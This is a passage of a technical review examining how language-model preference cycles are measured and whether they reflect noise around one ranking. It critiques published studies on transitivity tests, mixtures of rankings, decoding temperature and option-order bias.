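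Averaging over different questions has a similar effect. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no three of the 20 models they compared formed a cycle. When they kept only one randomly chosen answer for each comparison on each instruction, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

### Rates with no solution

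Under Bradley–Terry, the cycle rate can't exceed 25%, whatever the utilities and however large the noise. Other choosers can exceed it.

The standard example comes from Condorcet, who noticed that a majority of voters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a language model contains three rankings: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. For each answer, it draws one at random with equal probability and follows it exactly. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so p, q and r are all 2/3, and the cycle rate is 8/27 + 1/27, or 1/3.

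If the modeller puts 1/3 into the inverse formula, it asks for an x whose hyperbolic cosine is 0.82. No such x exists, because a hyperbolic cosine is never below 1. This is a useful failure, since it tells her that the Bradley–Terry assumption is wrong. (If the language model drew one ranking and used it for all three answers, it would never produce a cycle, so it matters how often the ranking changes.)

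In this model, by contrast, recording the majority of 11 answers raises the cycle rate from 33% to 68%, because the majority preferences form a cycle and more answers reveal those preferences more reliably. The effect of repeating questions is therefore one way to test whether a language model's cycles are noise.

Less balanced mixtures are a bigger problem. If the language model follows the ranking A-B-C 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, the cycle rate is 17%. The formula accepts this rate and returns an x of 0.74, although nothing in the language model corresponds to that number.

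### Published rates

The table lists some published rates and the noise parameter the formula gives for each. The values in the last column come directly from the inversion, with no correction for spacing, repeats or ties.

| Source | Language model and options | How the researchers obtained each preference | Reported rate | x from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Largest of 23 models; 500 possible states of the world | 20 sampled answers, 10 in each order | Below 1% | Above 2.57 |
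| Autenrieth | GPT-5.1; 144 classroom scenarios | 10 sampled answers, 5 in each order | 0.22% | 3.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo; responses to instructions | Answer probabilities averaged over both orders; near-ties count as ties | 3.98% to 8.45% | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | The same | The same, but no ties | 0.25% to 2.86% | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo; responses to instructions | Answer probabilities averaged over both orders; near-ties count as ties | 20.87% to 22.86% | 0.3 to 0.5 |
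| Xu and colleagues | The same | The same, but no ties | 0.25% to 1.99% | 2.2 to 3.3 |

The first of these is the best known and the hardest to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues write that they sampled triples at random. They refer readers to an appendix for the method, but that appendix lists the study's limitations in the conference version and contains robustness checks in the preprint. Neither appendix explains how they scored a triple.

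This matters because another figure in the conference version is hard to reconcile with the usual definition, under which random answers should give a cycle rate of at most 25%. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a baseline model that answers "A" or "B" at random and report its "log probability of cycles" as −0.484, which is 33% if the logarithm is base 10 and 62% if it is natural. The baseline's average confidence (the share of answers that went to the more popular option) is 58.7%. Twenty coin flips per pair would give 58.8%, so the simulated answers seem to be as expected and the discrepancy probably comes from how the triples were scored. GPT-4o's value is −1.61, which is 2.5% in base 10 and 20% in natural logarithms. Both are above 1%, so either GPT-4o is not among "the largest LLMs" or the two figures measure different things. The scoring in the released code is worth checking before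 relying on the 1% figure.

It is also unclear how Mazeika and colleagues chose their triples. If they drew them from the 8,965 pairs they asked about, which their procedure chose partly for similar utility, the options in each triple would be unusually close in utility and the cycle rate would be higher than for random triples from the full list.

Autenrieth is clearer about his procedure. He sampled 10,000 triples and found 22 cycles, a rate of 0.22%. Allowing only for chance in which triples were sampled, the rate for the full table could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14% to 0.33%, which corresponds to x values between 3.2 and 3.6. The elicitation is a much bigger source of uncertainty. For each of 48 teaching principles, he wrote one scenario that embodied it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it, so GPT-5.1 had to compare such things as adapting material for visually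 impaired learners with portraying Western culture as superior. Contrasts like these spread the utilities out and make cycles rare. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times on 74% of pairs.

His use of ten answers per pair also allows ties, and 1,018 of the 10,296 pairs split five to five. (A summary table in the same paper implies nearly twice as many.) He compares GPT-5.1's 99.78% transitivity with the roughly 75% expected from random answers. The 75% figure is correct for one answer per pair, but with ten random answers, about a quarter of all pairs would tie. If a triple containing a tie can't count as a cycle, random answering would produce cycles in 10.7% of triples, and the baseline would be 89%. GPT-5.1 is still far more consistent than chance, but the gap is smaller than in his comparison.

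Xu and colleagues show how much the treatment of ties can matter. They set the decoding temperature to 0 and averaged the judge's probabilities for the two answers over both orders, without sampling. In their main results, a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie, so a triple could violate transitivity without forming a cycle, as when A beat B, B beat C, and A tied with C. GPT-3.5-Turbo violated transitivity on more than a fifth of instructions when ties were counted, but on 2% or fewer when they were not. The formula converts the first rate into an x of at most 0.5 and the second into an x of at least 2.2, although both rates come from the same outputs of the same model.

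The lower figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo is particularly misleading. This judge mostly followed the position of the responses. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order reversed at least one of its three preferences, so averaging over both orders left its preferences close to 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as one toward longer responses, tipped these near-even preferences in a consistent direction and so kept them transitive. A modeller would infer from the 1% cycle rate that this judge was decisive, when it hardly distinguished the responses.

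The prompt also changed the rate. With the closely matched triple and no ties imposed afterwards, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 23 instructions when it answered directly and on 47 when it reasoned first. When it reasoned first and could also declare a tie, there were 92 violations.

These rates come from studies that used different options, numbers of answers, prompts and rules for ties, and each of those can change the rate by as much as a real difference between language models would. The table therefore can't show whether GPT-5.1 is less noisy than GPT-4-Turbo. It is reasonable to compare language models by cycle rate within a single study that treats them all alike, such as the one in which Mazeika and colleagues found that the rate fell with scale. Even then, a larger model's rate could be lower because the values it assigns to the options are further apart, not because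 its errors are smaller.

### What choice frequencies add

Very different choosers can share a cycle rate. The three in this table all have a rate of 9%.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, x = 1.26 | 78% | 78% | 93% |
| Lapse rate of 0.2, options very far apart | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixture of rankings: A-B-C 90.3%, B-C-A and C-A-B 4.85% each | 95% | 95% | 90% |

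The inverse formula treats all three choosers as if they were the first. An agent built from it would choose the worse of two neighbouring options 22% of the time, which is more than twice the true rate for the chooser with lapses and more than four times that for the mixture. A researcher who had the choice frequencies for each pair would see the difference after a few hundred answers per pair. In the mixture, A beats C less often than it beats B, which is the opposite of what Bradley–Terry predicts.

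Cycle counts also ignore how far a preference is from 50%. Xu and colleagues give the example of a judge that always prefers A to B and B to C. If it prefers A to C 49% of the time, this counts as a violation, just as it would if it never preferred A to C, but 51% would not count as one.

They propose a graded measure to address this. For each pair in a triple, it uses Bradley–Terry to predict the win rate from those of the other two pairs, then measures how far the prediction is from the observed rate. In one of their examples, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the observed rate was 72%. Counting cycles would not reveal this gap. The graded measure also separates the two judges more reliably. It is between 0.11 and 0.14 when GPT-4-Turbo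 is the judge and about 0.26 when GPT-3.5-Turbo is, and it stays the same whether or not near-ties count as ties.

Counting cycles discards information even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a researcher already knows the order of three evenly spaced options and wants only to estimate x. When x is 2.57, the three answers carry about 4.5 times as much statistical information about x as whether they formed a cycle, so she would need about 4.5 times as many triples to reach the same precision from cycles alone.

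The frequencies also remove the problem with repeats. Anyone who has p, q and r can compare studies that used different numbers of repeats by calculating the cycle rate for one answer per pair, for the majority of 11 answers, or for any other number. Calculating the frequencies from a cycle rate requires assuming a choice model, and the most consequential assumption in that model is that the cycles come from noise around a single ranking.

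## Whether language-model cycles are noise around one ranking

If a language model has a single ranking and its cycles come from random error, asking each question more often should make the cycles disappear. Researchers can therefore test Premise 1 using choice frequencies, without looking inside the model. Two studies from 2026 did this, and both found patterns that ordinary noise around one ranking doesn't produce. They disagree about whether a mixture of rankings is a better explanation.

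### Three tests for a table of choices

If a chooser picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time too. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that this is the same as requiring majority preferences to be transitive.

Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts how often A must beat C. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The idea is that C is further below A than B is, so choosing between A and C should be at least as easy as choosing between A and B. A chooser that picks A over C only 75% of the time violates the condition without producing a cycle.

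The third test applies to the general random utility model, in which the chooser draws a ranking for every choice. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The chance of drawing a ranking with A above C therefore can't be lower than the chance of drawing one that meets both of the other conditions, and this gives the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

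If choices come from a mixture of rankings, and A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, then A must beat C at least 90% of the time. In general, the rate at which A beats C must be at least the rate at which A beats B plus the rate at which B beats C, minus 1. With up to five options, a table of choice rates fits some mixture of rankings if and only if every triple satisfies this inequality in every order. With six or more options, the table must also meet further conditions.

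A mixture of rankings can produce cycles. A chooser that draws at random from the rankings of Condorcet's three voters picks A over B with probability 2/3, B over C with probability 2/3, and A over C with probability 1/3. It fails weak transitivity but passes the triangle test, because the left side of the inequality is exactly 1, the maximum allowed. A chooser that always picks A over B and B over C, but flips a coin between A and C, passes weak transitivity because it still picks A over C half the time. No mixture of rankings can describe this second chooser, because the left side of its inequality is 1.5.

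The table shows which tests each kind of chooser must pass.

| Choice model | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, with or without a constant lapse rate | Always | Always | Always |
| Thurstonian, same variance for every option | Always | Always | Always |
| Thurstonian, separate variance for each option | Always | Can fail | Always |
| Independent errors of any shape | Can fail | Can fail | Always |
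| Mixture of rankings | Can fail | Can fail | Always |
| One ranking, with a separate error rate of up to 50% for each pair | Always | Can fail | Can fail |

Every independent-noise model passes the triangle test, because adding a fresh error to each option's utility amounts to drawing a ranking at random. Failing the test is therefore evidence against the usual noise models as well as against mixtures.

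### The same argument about people

Psychologists have argued over these tests for decades. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) screened participants for a tendency to choose in circles, then offered them gambles ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. They tended to take the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose odds were hard to tell apart, but the better odds when comparing the two extremes, which completed a cycle. The cycle came from a systematic way of comparing options, so more repetitions would not remove it.

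Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) replied in *Transitivity of Preferences* that a person who moves between several consistent rankings can also fail weak transitivity. They tested the triangle inequalities instead and found that a mixture of rankings fitted most people's choices. Birnbaum objects that average choice rates hide too much. In his true-and-error model, a person has one true pattern of preferences during a session and makes mistakes at rates that can differ between pairs. Asking every question twice in a session helps separate true patterns from mistakes, since the same circular pattern is unlikely to appear twice by mistake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times, because people decide faster when their preference is strong. They attribute a minority of violations to truly intransitive preferences. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity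 in paired comparisons data*, still describe the prevalence of human violations as debated.

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Tversky's gambles and some similar ones. In each of six formats, they collected 20 answers per pair of gambles, ten for each order of presentation. They calculated 600 Bayes factors, each comparing a transitive model with one that allows any choice rates. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against a mixture of rankings and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or following instructions. The mixture of rankings was usually the best description for every version except Llama 3 70B Instruct.

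This result does not distinguish a mixture from coin-flipping. With five options, about 5% of all possible tables of choice rates fit a mixture, and a table with 50% everywhere is well inside that region. A Bayes factor is higher for a model that rules out most possibilities and still covers the data, so coin-flip answers can favour the mixture by nearly 20 to 1. For weak transitivity, the odds are only about 1 to 1, because chance decides which option in each pair gets the majority. A language model that always picked the first gamble would also come out at 50% after Song and colleagues combined the two orders. The untuned versions, whose answers favoured the mixture most consistently, may have had no preference between the gambles.

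### Shortfalls in seven open-weight models

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models with public weights on four tasks of 50 items each. In the two tasks with right answers, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, which are matters of judgement, they chose which of two jokes is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit.

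They sorted the items in each table by average win rate. For every triple in that order, they measured how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of the larger of the other two rates, counting zero if it did not fall short, and then averaged over all triples. Some shortfall will appear by chance. To estimate how much, they fitted a rising curve that predicts each choice rate from the difference between two items' average win rates, and simulated 1,000 new tables from it.

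The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases. The test was then repeated separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and presentation order, to rule out effects of either. The excess remained in all 27 reported pairings of model and task (the paper omits Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives). Its median across the eight combinations ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, where the average shortfall was about nine percentage points more than sampling error would produce. All but one of the medians were above 0.01, or one percentage point. Even the excess of 0.0002 was statistically significant, so the sizes are more informative than the p-values.

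Holding the presentation order fixed does not remove a preference for the first option, however, and that preference can produce a cycle from a single ranking. Suppose a model ranks C above B above A, with utility gaps of 1 and Bradley–Terry noise, and adds 1.5 to the utility of whichever option comes first. If A always comes before B and C, and B before C, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 62% of the time. Averaging over both orders recovers the ranking, with C beating B and B beating A 65% of the time each, and C beating A 80% of the time.

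Chawla and colleagues' main test combines both orders, so a constant position bias can't explain its result. But it also combines four wordings, and the model might have a different ranking for each. Averaging over orders within a single wording would deal with both problems. The paper describes an order-averaged table, but its reported control results keep the orders separate.

The simulated comparison is also approximate because it assumes that equal differences in average win rate imply equal choice rates. This fails when options have similar utilities. For example, twelve options might follow a Bradley–Terry model with utilities of 8 and 5 for the top two and about 0 for the rest. The best option beats the runner-up 95% of the time, but their average win rates differ by only 0.09 because both beat nearly everything else. Two of the lower options whose utilities differ by 0.5 have average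 win rates 0.11 apart, yet the better one beats the other only 62% of the time. The error could make the expected shortfall too large or too small. It seems unlikely to explain an excess of nine percentage points, but it makes the smallest results hard to interpret.

### Does a shortfall rule out one ranking?

Violations of strong transitivity rule out the standard Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, which *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists as satisfying the condition. Chawla and colleagues take such violations to rule out a single noisy ranking, but a model with a separate variance for each option, such as the one Mazeika and colleagues fit, can produce them from one ranking.

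Choices can fall far short of strong transitivity when options have different error variances. For example, A, B and C could have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and independent normal errors with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. A then beats B essentially every time, and B beats C 58% of the time. A beats C only 66% of the time, although strong transitivity would require nearly 100%. The chooser has one ranking, but its judgement of C varies so much that even A often loses to C.

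A fairer test of this model would use moderate stochastic transitivity, the weaker property that normal errors do guarantee. The example passes because A beats C 66% of the time, which is more than the smaller of the other two rates (58%). He and Natenzon (2023) study models in which the choice rate depends on the utility difference divided by a measure of distance between the options, and prove that moderate transitivity is the only restriction this class places on choice rates. In a Thurstonian model, this distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. Chawla and colleagues do not report a test of moderate transitivity. Their table of controls has a column labelled MST, but it measures departures from the Bradley–Terry rule that the odds around a triangle multiply to 1.

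Refusals could have a similar effect. A constant lapse rate preserves strong transitivity because it pulls every choice rate toward 50% in the same proportion. But language models refuse more often in hard ethical cases, as Chawla and colleagues note. If a model picks at random whenever it has to choose between an old woman and a young man, but answers other questions normally, only the choice rate for that pair moves toward 50%. That rate can then fall below what strong transitivity requires, even though the model has only one ranking.

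Neither unequal normal errors nor coin flips on selected pairs can explain a lasting majority cycle, such as gpt-oss-20b's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. That makes this example stronger evidence against premise 1 than an average shortfall. But it is one of 19,600 triples, picked as an illustration, and the paper does not report how many others form full cycles.

### How many rankings?

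Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, the fitted model draws a ranking with probability equal to its weight, then chooses by Bradley–Terry with a lapse rate. They summarize the weights as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split.

The results for the car dilemmas show no clear relationship between the number of rankings a model has and the size of its shortfall. If mixtures caused the shortfalls, one might expect models with more rankings to have larger ones.

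| Model | Excess shortfall | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.086 | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.092 | 2.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.039 | 2.81 (fit did not converge well) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.086 | 2.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.026 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.078 | 4.89 |

A mixture of similar rankings would cause small shortfalls, so the number of rankings needn't predict their size. The cases with only one ranking are harder to explain. Gemma 4 31B has a larger excess than gpt-oss-20b, although the fit gives it a single ranking. Across all four tasks, all eight of the 28 pairings in which the fit finds essentially one ranking have an excess. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess is 0.077, the fifth largest in the study. A mixture can't explain the excess there, but separate variances, position bias or selective refusals might.

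The highest estimates should also be read with caution. A value of 4.89 is close to the limit of five, so it may mean only that no small number of rankings describes the choices well. In the researchers' simulations, recovery became less accurate with five rankings, and four of the 28 fits to real data did not converge well. All the fits combine answers from different wordings and orders, so some of the rankings may apply only to particular prompts.

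Some of the fitted rankings have a plausible meaning. In the answers that many people gave to the car dilemmas, the largest component (59%) favors saving children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favors saving doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the first. Gemma 3 12B's components are harder to interpret, since one spares pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers.

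On the factual tasks, the components look more like persistent mistakes. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the main one. A single noisy score would put Denver somewhere between those ranks, but none of these components does.

The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts choices. Chawla and colleagues divided the item pairs into five groups and predicted each group's choice rates from a fit to the other four. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without a lapse rate added to the ranking. Its largest gains were on half-lives and the car dilemmas. Because the predicted pairs were left out of the fit, the mixture's extra parameters alone don't explain the gains. But the comparison didn't include the natural competitor,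 a Thurstonian model with separate variances. Predicting better than Bradley–Terry also doesn't show that the mixture is right about how the choices arise.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests directly whether any mixture could produce a model's choices. The researchers wrote six sets of seven situations, with the sets ranging from most to least severe. Each situation in a set violates a different moral principle. In one set, for example, a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture, and an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Five language models had to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which situation in a pair was morally worse, and the researchers asked about every pair within a set in both orders. This produced 60 tables of 21 choice rates, one for each combination of model, set and order.

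They used the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token as choice rates, rather than sampling answers. The same prompt always gives the same probabilities, so sampling error can't explain a cycle in these tables. If the language models had followed a Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian model exactly, all 60 tables would have passed both the weak transitivity test and the mixture test.

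The table shows how many of each model's 12 tables passed each test. A ranking is decisive if the model follows it at least 90% of the time on every pair.

| Model | One ranking (weak transitivity) | One decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
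| All 60 tables | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

The 60% rate of transitive tables is much higher than chance. If the winner of each of the 21 pairs were picked at random, only 0.24% of tables would be transitive (5,040 of roughly 2.1 million possibilities). The choices are therefore highly ordered, although 24 tables contain at least one majority cycle.

Mixtures can explain cycles while keeping each ranking consistent, but in the detailed results none of the 24 tables with a majority cycle fits a mixture. All 13 tables that do fit a mixture also fit a single ranking, so a mixture isn't necessary to explain any of them.

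The detailed results list the same three situations as a cycle for both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in both presentation orders. In these situations, a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says he would never buy an American product. If all four cycles run in the same direction, as the notation suggests, neither chance nor a constant preference for the first option can explain them.

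Elsewhere, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases, and in eight it changed whether the table fitted one ranking at all. In the fifth set of situations, it almost exactly reversed Llama 4 Maverick's ranking of the seven principles, with only one neighbouring pair keeping its relative order. A strong position bias would produce this result if the researchers listed the principles in the same sequence throughout. A model that always answered "1" would then appear to have a perfect ranking, and reversing every question would reverse that ranking. Passing the weak transitivity test therefore does not prove that a model ranks the situations by how wrong they are.

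The researchers also averaged each model's 12 tables. Four of the five averages fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, although none was decisive. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 tables did. The four averages that fitted both put physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as people do. The researchers call this order an artifact of averaging. They write that the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' individual rankings, but their detailed results list GPT-5.2's pooled ranking for both orders of the fourth set.

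Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass. If several tables each fit a mixture, their average must too, and tables that don't fit can average to one that does, partly because averaging pulls extreme rates toward 50%. With up to five options, any table whose rates all lie between 1/3 and 2/3 fits a mixture. But averaging over the two orders is also the standard correction for position bias, and it can recover a ranking that the bias had hidden. The researchers averaged over orders and situations together, so their result can't show whether the fit is an artifact of averaging or the result of correcting for position bias. They have published all 60 tables, and averaging only the two orders for each set of situations would help settle this.

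### Can both studies be right?

A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is a general random utility model. Each component draws a ranking by adding random errors to its utilities, and a lapse is equivalent to drawing a ranking completely at random. Any table that Chawla and colleagues' model can generate must therefore pass the mixture test in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, and 47 of the 60 tables fail it. Adding more rankings to the mixture would not make them pass, because the test already allows all 5,040 rankings of seven principles.

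This counts against the mixture explanation for those five models and those moral questions. It does not directly refute the results of Chawla and colleagues, who used different models and options. They tested whether a mixture predicts better than a single ranking, not whether any mixture fits their tables exactly. A mixture could improve predictions on the car dilemmas without fitting the tables exactly.

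The exact test may also be too strict. Suppose a model picks A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. The left side of the triangle inequality is 1.06, above the limit of 1, so the model fails, but few modellers would care about a difference this small. At least three of the eight decisive tables fail the mixture test, possibly because of similarly small violations. The paper reports only whether each table passed, and its description of the test leaves the numerical tolerance blank. The size of each violation would be more useful than the 22% figure. This objection applies less to the 24 tables with majority cycles, which also fail the weak transitivity test.

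Presentation order is another possible reason for the conflict. In the earlier example of a model that favours the first option, the three choice rates of 62% pass the triangle test. If the utility gaps and the bias are four times as large, the rates rise to 88% and the left side of the inequality is about 1.64, which fails the test. A model with one ranking and a position bias can therefore fail every test when the order is fixed. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to both orders combined, which removes much of this effect. They also combined the wordings, which makes a mixture more likely to fit. The results could therefore conflict even if neither kind of model had several rankings within a single prompt.

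The studies also recorded different outputs. First-token probabilities come from a single pass through the model, before it has written anything, whereas Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers, some of them from models that reasoned first. A model that starts reasoning sometimes from the victims' ages and sometimes from their obedience to traffic signals could plausibly follow different rankings, as a mixture assumes. However, reasoning models do not always have higher effective numbers. Qwen 2.5 14B, which is not a reasoning model, has an effective number of 4.48 on half-lives, while the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B has 1.00.

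Several rankings could also influence the same answer. Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" whose combined views produce each answer, but their fitted model picks one member at random to decide alone. Each majority preference in the cycle of Condorcet's three voters would win 67% of the time if one voter, picked at random, answered each question, and 100% of the time if all three voted. With voting, the left side of the triangle inequality would be 2, so the choices would fail the mixture test by a wide margin even though every voter is consistent. Makhijani and Ugander develop a model of this kind, in which options compete on several noisy dimensions and the one ahead on most of them wins. With three dimensions, it can reproduce any choice rates for three options, so fitting a single triple would be no evidence for it. Tversky's explanation, that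 the chooser compares different features depending on the pair, could also produce cycles that repetition does not remove.

Asking about all three pairs in one conversation could help distinguish these explanations. If a model draws a ranking and keeps it for the whole conversation, its three answers should rarely form a cycle. If it votes, or compares different features for different pairs, the cycle should remain. Neither 2026 study did this. An absence of cycles would need careful interpretation, because a model that can see its earlier answers might adjust later ones to agree with them.

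The conversion has the best chance of working for a model like GPT-5.2, which had a single ranking in ten of its 12 tables. But only five of the 12 fitted any mixture of rankings, so Bradley–Terry could not have produced the other seven exactly. A modeller can therefore find a ranking that represents most of a language model's choices and still describe its errors wrongly. If those errors come from fixed features of the questions, they will recur whenever the same question does, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent errs at random each time.

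## How decoding temperature, option order and wording enter the fitted noise

Premise 2 also requires the fitted noise to come from the language model rather than from the elicitation. Decoding temperature, option order and wording can each change the fitted noise in a different way.

### Temperature and one-token answers

For a model that answers with a single token, the effect of temperature is exact. The sampling rule gives each token a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the model's internal score for the token and T is the decoding temperature. Dividing the probability of "A" by that of "B" and taking the logarithm gives

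ln(P(A)/P(B)) = (s(A) − s(B))/T

Temperature therefore divides every log-odds by T. If β₁ is the value that a Bradley–Terry fit returns at a temperature of 1, the same model at temperature T has

β = β₁/T

The table applies this to three evenly spaced options whose neighbours are one unit of log-odds apart at a temperature of 1.

| Decoding temperature | Log-odds between neighbours | Better neighbour wins | Cycle rate |
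|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 62% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 12.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 2.8% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 98% | 0.06% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% | 0% |

Halving the temperature cuts the cycle rate from 12.7% to 2.8%, although the model and its scores stay the same. A modeller therefore needs to know both the temperature used for the questionnaire and the temperature at which the real model will run. In the Pac-Man example, a cycle rate of 1% gave a β of 0.51, and the agent took the best outcome 92% of the time. If the questionnaire used a temperature of 1 and the real model runs at 0.5, β should double to 1.02, and the agent takes the best outcome 99.4% of the time.

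Top-p sampling, which many systems use, can also make the formula fail. It keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a model that gives "A" a probability of 95% will never answer "B", so its β will look infinite. Buchanan and Foster set the threshold to 1 to avoid this.

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the token with the higher score, so sampling adds no noise. One answer at 0 is the same as the majority answer from unlimited samples at 1. Any cycle that remains must come from the scores, which can shift from one question to the next because each pair of options is a separate prompt. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven open-weight models directly, which rules out sampling noise, and corrected them for option order. Among triples in which the first two choices made a cycle possible, the rate of cycles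 ranged from zero for Llama 3.1 70B to 4.3% for Qwen 3 8B.

β₁ itself does belong to the model, but developers can change it without changing what the model prefers. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B toward the same, almost risk-neutral attitude to investments, with target slopes of 1, 2 and 4 units of log-odds per unit of utility. The fitted slopes came out at 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99. In terms of choices, the copy with a slope of 4 at a temperature of 4 should behave like the copy with a slope of 1 at a temperature of 1.

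### What a stable ranking leaves open

To check whether temperature affected their results, Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures. The fitted means had correlations above 0.99. For GPT-4o, the number of answers per prompt mattered more than the temperature.

The high correlation between the means fitted at different temperatures is good evidence that the ranking and relative spacing of the outcomes are stable, which is what the study needed. It is not evidence about the noise scale, because doubling every fitted mean at one temperature would not change the correlation. The formula β₁/T predicts a near-perfect correlation, since a lower temperature stretches all the log-odds by the same factor. A modeller could therefore see r above 0.99 between two temperatures and still get β wrong by a factor of two. The reported check covers only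 the means, so she would have to compare the fitted choice probabilities herself.

### Models that write before they answer

The formula does not apply to a model that reasons in text before it chooses. Temperature then acts on every token of the reasoning, and the final letter may be almost certain once the reasoning is written, so the randomness comes from which line of reasoning the model writes.

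Lowering the temperature can change which option a model chooses more often. Suppose a model starts its answer with one of eight words. One has a probability of 30% and always leads to B, while the other seven have 10% each and always lead to A. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses A 70% of the time. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, so the weights are 0.09 for B and 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 for A, and the model chooses A only 44% of the time. Applying β₁/T to the original 70% would predict 84% for A at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses B.

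Degli Esposti (2026), in *Calibrating the Instrument*, measured noise in such a setting. He gave a DeepSeek model the background stories of 120 residents of an invented Italian town and had it answer as each of them. Each simulated resident rated their trust in the town council from 1 to 10, read a council message about the water pipes, wrote three reactions spread over an imagined day, and rated their trust again. To isolate the noise, he repeated this 20 times for each of three residents with the same message. The standard deviation of the change in trust was 0.81 points at a temperature of 0.2, 0.74 at 0.5 and 0.77 at 0.7.

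If the ratings were one-token choices with a bell-shaped spread, their standard deviation would shrink with the square root of the temperature. A standard deviation of 0.77 at temperature 0.7 would fall to about 0.41 at 0.2. With 60 runs per temperature, each estimate has a standard error of around 9%, so we could miss a modest trend but not one this large. The standard deviation of the difference between two identical runs for all 120 residents also did not increase with temperature; it was 1.40, 1.38 and 1.30 as temperature rose.

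One plausible explanation is that small differences in the written reactions accumulate and affect the final rating, even at a temperature of 0.2. This can't fully explain the variation, because the first rating, which comes before any reaction, also differed between sessions. One resident's initial trust was 7, 8 or 9 in different sessions. The experiment did not test a temperature of 0, and ratings on a scale are not choices between pairs, so its numbers don't convert into a β. They do show that a modeller shouldn't rescale the noise of a model that writes at length by dividing by T, and has to measure it at the temperature she cares about.

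### The same letter in both orders

Option order is a different problem because its effect on an answer can be completely predictable. Mazeika and colleagues found that, on pairs where a model had no confident preference, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders turns either bias into a 50–50 preference.

They argue for recording it this way because a model uses the fixed letter to express indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. Asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. The model evidently responds to the options and chooses by letter only when they are close in value. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to order-averaged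 answers also predicted held-out preferences markedly better than those fitted without averaging.

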